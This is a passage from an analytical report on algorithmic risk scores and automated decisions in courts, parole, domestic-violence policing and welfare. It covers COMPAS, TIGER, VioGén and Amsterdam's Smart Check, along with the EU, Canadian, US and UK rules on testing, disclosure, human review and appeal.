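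A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so it is unclear how the judge should act on them. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court failed to protect due process. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that an appeal court would struggle to enforce.

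Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the justices had not understood the tool. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from the vendor.

The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But this case alone cannot confirm the judge's claim, because there is no sentence made without the score to compare. A court record can show which reasons a judge gave and what the law allows. Researchers need many cases and a comparison group, as in the Dane County trial, to learn whether scores change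 decisions.

Other states had different rules at the time of the ruling. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, while Indiana's Supreme Court had said that scores could affect how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length.

### Ewert and the duty to check

Wisconsin's court allowed a tool that nobody had validated for the state's population, as long as judges received a warning. Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a similar lack of validation broke the law. Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had challenged five tests that the prison service used to assess risk. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted absences.

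The Correctional Service of Canada has a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty by using psychological and risk-assessment tests without evidence that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. According to a digest in Law Times, the court also relied on a section of the statute that acknowledges systemic discrimination against Indigenous people in prison. Continuing to use tests whose accuracy had long been in doubt could perpetuate that discrimination.

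Ewert did not have to prove that the tests overstated his risk. He could hardly have done so from prison, because a validation study needs the records of many prisoners, which the prison service holds. His complaint also shows that an agency's promise to check its tests may be unreliable. The service admitted there were concerns about the tests and said it would seek an independent opinion, but never did, according to Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*. It closed his complaint in 2005, saying it would review its tools. Two courts relied on that promised review when they dismissed his case in 2007, but the service never completed the research.

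Almost two decades after Ewert complained, the court declared that the service had broken the law. But the declaration did not itself ban the tests or reverse earlier decisions about prisoners.

### Louisiana: no parole without a low score

Louisiana's prison service and Louisiana State University (LSU) developed a risk score called TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant. ProPublica and Verite News investigated the score in 2025. One of its creators told ProPublica that it was meant to direct counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. The parole board began considering the scores in 2018. The scores could also help prisoners. LSU describes a man whom the state released after 44 years, partly because his score was low.

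The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) made a low risk score a requirement for parole. Since August 2024, the board has been able to grant parole only to prisoners who have a low score and meet four other conditions. They must have committed no major disciplinary offence for three years, completed 100 hours of preparation for release if their prison offers it, finished any drug treatment they need, and completed a course in literacy, general education or job skills.

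A prisoner can meet the first four conditions through effort, but the fifth depends mostly on the prisoner's past. ProPublica reports that TIGER's inputs include work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, but nothing the prisoner has done to reform. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole.

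Calvin Alexander was 70 and nearly blind, used a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because his score was moderate. A parole violation decades earlier, for drinking and staying out after curfew, had counted heavily against him.

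Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal record, but his hearing was in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 in 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 do not, and he may be one of the 60. Calculating an error rate requires the outcomes of everyone with that score, and journalists did not choose these two men at random. The comparison does show that Allen could respond to his score and Alexander could not. The legal scholar Sonja Starr told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so the new rule appears to increase punishment retroactively, which the US Constitution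 forbids.

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, said it would clear a backlog of unrealistic applications. But the board was already hearing 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. In January 2026 ProPublica compared the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
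| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole at the earlier rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. By this measure, about three quarters of the fall in releases came from fewer hearings and the rest from a stricter board. The score is only one reason there were fewer hearings. It led officials to cancel at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024, but the law also lengthened the required period of good behaviour from one year to three. The board's director also says that reforms in 2017 had already led to the release of many prisoners with easier cases.

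Even prisoners who get a hearing may be denied parole. Tyrone Charles, who had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20, had a hearing in July 2025. One board member voted against him, and he stayed in prison because the law now requires a unanimous vote. A prisoner's chances also depend partly on who hears the case. Two of Landry's appointees have voted for release in about 21% of cases, while the board's chair has done so nearly twice as often.

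Even so, the board seems to have chosen reasonably well when it had more discretion. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that about 23% of parolees return to custody within five years. Earlier state figures show a rate of 40.3% for people who served their full sentences. Some of that gap must come from the board picking safer people, so it does not measure the benefit of parole itself. The board's chair credits "individualized reviews", which the new rule now denies to people with moderate scores. Anyone tracked for five years left prison before that rule.

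The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) has since made one exception, creating a separate route to parole for some prisoners facing deportation that does not require a low score. The low-score rule remained in place after the 2026 session, and the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) keeps it for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. For most crimes committed since August 2024, a score makes no difference, because the state has abolished parole for them.

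### VioGén and women with low scores

Spain's VioGén system rates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, so its most serious mistakes are false negatives, where it rates the risk too low. When a woman reports violence, a police officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers into the software, which rates the risk from negligible to extreme. The rating helps determine what protection she gets. It also affects how often police reassess her case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

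An extreme rating from VioGén brings 24-hour police protection. Malaga's specialist unit handles about ten reports a day, and nine or ten women a month receive this rating, according to a BBC article that Alliance for Hope republished. That is roughly 3% of reports.

In 2024 Spain had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them rated as facing little risk. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by the Star, cites official figures showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The true figures are probably higher, since some women never report a second attack. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after an assessment.

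A review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims had negligible or low VioGén risk scores, according to the AI Incident Database's *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores*. If a medium score or higher counts as a flag, the false negative rate for these killings was 56%.

Even so, the ratings appear to do better than chance, because most women have low ratings. If 83% of women were in the two lowest categories when these killings took place, the other 17% accounted for 44% of the deaths. That would make a woman with a higher rating nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman in the two lowest categories. The estimate is rough, because the 83% comes from a single point in time. It may also understate how well the ratings identify danger, since women with higher ratings get more protection.

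A higher risk rating does not guarantee safety. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who wanted to change the locks on her home. She died in a fire there after her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key. By the review's criteria, a medium rating like hers would count as a success for the software, even though it did not protect her.

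Officers can change a rating, but The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that they almost always accepted it. Inside Telecom's *The Algorithm Declared Her Safe, Then Her Husband Took Her Life* gives the acceptance rate as 95%. By comparison, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS and similar tools in about 10% of cases. High agreement could mean the ratings are usually right, or that officers have stopped questioning them. Accepting the rating may also protect officers from blame, as the bail recommendation seems to have protected Kentucky's judges.

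VioGén's questions may miss some danger. An external audit criticised them as rigid and said the system underestimates psychological violence, according to elDiario.es's *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022).

VioGén's defenders answer that women were less safe before it. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But Spain also passed a major law against gender violence in 2004, which may explain part of the fall.

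In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system. Lowering the thresholds would reduce false negatives, but about 76,000 of the active cases in 2024 were rated as posing little risk. If many of those women moved into higher categories and the number of officers stayed the same, the women in most danger could get less protection.

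## Checks before a system is used: testing, disclosure and impact assessment

Louisiana's legislators made a low risk score a condition of parole, although the score's developers had built it to direct counselling and job training. Comparing the two purposes before the law passed could have revealed the problem. Several other faults were also visible in advance. A patient group warned about the liver score's five-year limit three years before the scheme began, and government lawyers objected to Robodebt before the first bills went out.

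### Eight steps before launch

An agency can look for such faults in a sensible order:

1. Decide whether to automate at all. This requires figures on how well staff make the decision now, because without them nobody can tell whether software is an improvement.
2. Choose the target variable and justify it in writing. A hospital that wrote "we want to know who is ill, but we will predict bills" would have had to think about patients who skip appointments.
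3. Test the system on each group it will affect, using a fairness measure chosen before anyone sees the results.
4. Consult the people affected while they can still persuade the agency to drop the project.
5. Publish the purpose, inputs, target and test results.
6. If a company supplies the software, write a right to inspect and test it into the contract.
7. Run a small trial in which staff handle some cases the old way, for comparison.
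8. Decide in advance which results would end the project and who can end it. People who have spent years on a system usually want more time.

There is plenty of guidance of this kind. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, published a framework for buying and using AI in March 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, presents hypothetical cases that apply it to police reports, public defence and prison classification, but these can't show whether following the framework prevents harm. Amsterdam took most of these steps with a real system.

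### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to do this first screening instead of the caseworker. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

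The city took unusual care. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. Officials assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted the firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. A flag alone could not lead to a refusal, because staff still had to investigate the application and decide.

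The target variable, whether a case was worth investigating, was a weaker point. The model learned from staff labels on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

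In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate, and that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. The developers continued, but removed age and cut the number of inputs to 15, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses.

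### Bias found and corrected

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

To judge fairness, officials compared the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is instead calculated only among people whose applications did not need investigating. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Figures from Lighthouse Reports show that the choice of measure matters.

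| Measure for the first model | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. On the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

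Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for people whose applications had not needed investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and facts that were more common among non-Western applicants.

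The nationality gap almost disappeared on the city's measure. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the correction widened the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected from the fairness theorems, and it increased an existing bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality alone could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

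### The pilot

In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its bias reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model sent more people to investigators than before and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that needed investigating.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, because errors were far more common in the training cases than among real applicants. This was one cause of the extra investigations, and raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

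The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's design may explain part of the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications, but the article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If there was no parallel screening, both sides were comparing the pilot with a different period, when the applicants may have been different. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have avoided this problem.

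It is also fair to call a gap this size "inconclusive" in a pilot this small. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. It would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women identically.

### The decision to stop

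In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Some of the team wanted about a year more to improve the model. The city council backed his decision the following April.

His caution is understandable after the childcare benefits scandal, but no trial could meet that condition. A larger sample can only narrow the range of plausible gaps, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. A numerical condition would have been more useful, for example that the model must not wrongly flag any group more often than caseworkers did.

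On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city spent roughly €535,000, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped before using it routinely. Finding out that the system was not ready cost the city far less than the hundreds of millions Australia has had to repay.

The Participation Council's members read it differently. Their main objection, made 20 months earlier, did not depend on any bias test. If profiling every applicant to find a few frauds is disproportionate, it is still disproportionate when the model is unbiased. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in person. She and her colleagues had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

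Both readings leave out that Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. The pilot was worth running, but the city has so far made little use of its most valuable result, the evidence of bias in caseworkers' decisions.

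De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amsterdam has since moved a little in that direction. Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes software, in use since July 2025, that identifies qualifying requests for local tax relief. An employee makes the final decision. If the software overlooks someone, that person will probably wait longer for an answer rather than face an investigation.

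### The EU's high-risk rules

Amsterdam did most of this voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will make much of it compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, courts, public benefits and medical devices. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and register its use.

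Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards developers were meant to follow were late. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

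| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including social scoring and some crime prediction |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as public benefits, policing and courts |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

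The ban on crime prediction is limited to predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a police force can still use a score to support an assessment that rests on verifiable facts about a crime.

If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the company generally has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt, which just did arithmetic.

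National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause, but the main duties the Act places on a benefit office or police force are paused. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the amendment for postponing this problem without fixing it. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

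One change in the amended Act should help auditors sooner. It lets organisations that use AI systems, as well as developers of high-risk ones, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an agency may be unable to tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Britain's benefits department, which is no longer bound by EU law, has the same problem.

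### SyRI and secret risk profiles

Older law already limits secret profiling by European agencies. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Authorities had applied it to whole neighbourhoods, mainly poor ones.

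The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not have to tell residents that it had processed their data. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued.

The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But it held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was too opaque to verify and had too few safeguards for such a large intrusion. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but said the secrecy made this impossible to check.

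Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted a secret formula in the *Loomis* case as long as judges received warnings about it. The cases differ, since Loomis had been convicted and had seen his own scores, while most people in SyRI's data were suspected of nothing. Still, the Dutch court more sensibly put the burden on the government, because when a government keeps a model secret, only the government can show that the model is fair.

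### Canada, the United States and Britain

Canada's federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. Officials fill in a questionnaire about matters such as access to services, sensitive data and the scope for appeal. Their answers produce a score that places the system at a level from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels require stronger safeguards, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the policy also covers systems that follow fixed rules, so it could have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. But officials assess their own projects, so if they underestimate the harm, they may also lower the safeguards required.

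In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects, including those on civil rights, before using it. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum dropped a separate duty, introduced in 2024, to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It does not bind state courts, local police or county child welfare agencies, which run most of the American public systems described so far.

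Britain relies more on publication. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. One of these records covers the fraud model used on Ruth's claim. The requirement is not in an Act of Parliament, and departments may withhold details that could help people cheat.

### How much the published records reveal

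Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the British requirement began. A short register is hard to interpret because a missing entry can mean either that an agency has no such tool or that it has not reported one.

A detailed entry can also mislead. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model's data sources, human checks and impact assessments, and marks it as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, but it still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff. It does not give the pilot's results, so readers cannot tell from it why the city abandoned the model.

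Agencies that buy software depend on what the seller tells them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about design, data, testing and oversight. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 completed sheets and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and officials. The answers often lacked the detail about design, evaluation and governance that agencies need to make a decision. Some vendors saw the sheets as marketing, and fear of lawsuits and competitors discouraged frank answers. The coalition mostly checks the sheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

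Kuehnert and colleagues still consider the sheets useful for starting a conversation, if agencies follow up with tests or an outside evaluation. Companies that volunteer to fill in a public form are probably more open than the rest, so the typical vendor may reveal even less. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that when researchers investigating Denmark's welfare fraud algorithms contacted the supplier NNIT, it cited confidentiality and did not disclose any human rights checks made before it signed the contract. An agency has the most power to demand such information before it signs a contract.

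Direct testing reveals much more, and it doesn't have to expose anyone's private data. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But an agency could offer independent auditors the same access before launch, and a purchase contract could require a vendor to cooperate.

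### Who can object

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published its impact assessment and an outside peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Even with the documents public, applicants could not tell how the system had treated their own files, so they compared cases and guessed at the rules. They also described the strain of long waits, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, and some of their complaints concern the visa process in general. Even so, a document that describes a system's overall risks does not tell an applicant what to correct.

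Canadian applicants can challenge a refusal, but the assessment process gives them no direct way to dispute an official's answers to the questionnaire. If officials rate the effect of a delay as minor, someone who lost a job while waiting cannot have that rating changed. In the EU, public bodies will send their assessments of fundamental rights to a regulator, and the public database will contain a summary. Police forces will not have to enter a summary, and their registrations will be in a section closed to the public. People will be able to complain to the regulator, but they will find it difficult to dispute an assessment they have not read in full.

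Amsterdam's Participation Council had better access than most people get. Its members heard detailed presentations, questioned the developers and got several inputs removed, but they could not stop the project. The council ceased to exist in 2024. The groups that sued over SyRI knew far less about the model they challenged, but they succeeded because they could take their objection to a judge.

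## Explanation, human review, appeal and compensation

Few people get to object before an agency or insurer starts using an automated system. Most learn about it only after a refusal, if at all. Their options then depend on where they live, whether a human took part in the decision, and whether they are well enough to challenge it.

### Seven steps after a refusal

Walter, the invented 84-year-old whose insurer stopped paying for his nursing facility on day 16, might need seven things to put the matter right.

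| Step | Walter's question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What have you decided, and did software play a part? | The insurer |
| Reasons | Which facts about me led to this? | The physician who signed the denial, through the insurer |
| Access to the logic | Why did you review my case on day 15? | The insurer, with information from the tool's developer |
| Review | Can someone at the insurer change the result? | A clinician who did not make the first decision |
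| Independent appeal | Was the decision right? | A reviewer outside the insurer |
| Repayment | Who pays for the days I covered myself? | The insurer |
| Correction for others | Did you do this to anyone else? | The insurer, with a regulator checking |

Medicare's rules entitle Walter to written notice at least two days before his coverage ends and to a fast decision from an outside reviewer. The standard notice does not mention software, so he probably won't know to ask about the timing of the review. General disclosure would not help him much either. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) explains a new Australian duty to describe such software in privacy policies. Readers can learn from a privacy policy that an organisation uses a program, but not what the program did in their case.

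The insurer appears in nearly every row because Walter cannot tell whether the developer, the coordinator or the physician made the mistake, and he has a contract with none of them. The organisation that refuses someone should therefore answer to that person, then recover the cost from its vendor if the vendor was at fault. European data protection law handles compensation similarly. If an agency and its vendor are both responsible for harm from the same unlawful use of data, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can then recover the other's share. Individual officials should answer for what they controlled, such as signing a denial without reading the file, but not for a threshold their managers set.

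### Two credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A separate directive covers the police. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

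Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. If only the bank had made a decision, the agency owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

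The case was about a loan, but its reasoning could extend to a benefit office that nearly always follows a vendor's score. The court did not say how often an office would have to follow the score for that reasoning to apply.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much a person may learn about the logic behind an automated decision. The CJEU took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, so a complex formula is not enough. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied and how it used her data, which it can do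 by showing how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

Such an explanation can expose a bad target variable. Suppose a European hospital used the formula that denied nurse visits to Maria, the patient who skipped appointments because she lost pay. The hospital might tell her, "Your care cost $7,000 last year. If it had cost $8,750, we would have offered you visits." Maria would learn that the hospital had ranked her by her bills rather than her illness, and she could object on that ground. By contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let Eric Loomis check his answers to the COMPAS questions but not how they were weighted.

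Article 22 still does little for people when an official genuinely decides their case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. When an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the decision, but it does not entitle the person to a different result. Like the Act's other rules for listed high-risk systems, it is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

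### Britain loosens its rule

Britain has replaced the version of Article 22 it inherited with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

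Ruth, the benefit claimant, gets none of these safeguards if the official's check of her tenancy agreement counts as "meaningful human involvement". She could argue that the model's flag was itself a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, but British courts do not have to follow that ruling. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful, which could clarify the law or let a government classify a cursory check as meaningful.

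The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* summarises its test for human review. Every time, the reviewer must look at the case before the decision takes effect, be able to change the outcome, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

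The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The figures do not measure whether the checks caught any errors.

### Rights against American agencies and insurers

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process is older and less specific. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to offer a hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost the government. A high error rate in the software should strengthen the case for more safeguards, but claimants often need a court order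 to find out the rate, as they did in Idaho.

Due process binds governments but usually not private insurers, so several states have passed laws about insurers' use of AI. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

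These laws would not help Walter, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. It also exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance law. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. But requiring a doctor to decide does little if the doctor barely reviews the case, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

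### Does human review protect anyone?

Most of these laws treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that relying on one can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

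Green argues that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad advice and reject good advice. In London, for example, police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He concludes that requiring a reviewer gives little protection, but reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it would not trust to decide alone. He cites Austria's employment service, which promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

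Human reviewers can also take the blame for a system's errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

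Green's first step is too general. Reviewers can catch errors if they have something to check the output against. Allegheny County's child welfare workers did, but the clinicians given biased X-ray advice did not. Walter's physician could learn of his infection from the nursing notes without knowing anything about nH Predict.

Green also says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That works only for omissions that developers can foresee, and part of a reviewer's job is to notice the others.

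His second step is more convincing. An agency that cites human review as a reason to use a flawed tool should have to show that the review works. Green would require the agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and to win public approval before using it. An agency could gather some of that evidence by adding files with known errors to reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many of the errors they catch.

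Review is unlikely to pass such a test unless four conditions hold.

- Reviewers need time. Someone with 200 files to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- They need information from outside the system, such as the medical notes or the claimant's own account. Green cites evidence that people also use predictions better if they form a view before seeing them.
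- They need authority to change the result. Arkansas's nurses could see that someone needed more care but could not add hours.
- They must not suffer for disagreeing. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) conveys the regulator's view that reviewers should be confident of this. A bonus for short nursing stays would undermine it even if no manager ever criticised an extension.

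### What 1,000 denials reveal

Someone whom a reviewer fails can appeal. Medicare Advantage has unusually good figures on what happens next. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Rounded to 12% and 80%, the rates give this result:

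| Outcome | Per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 96 |
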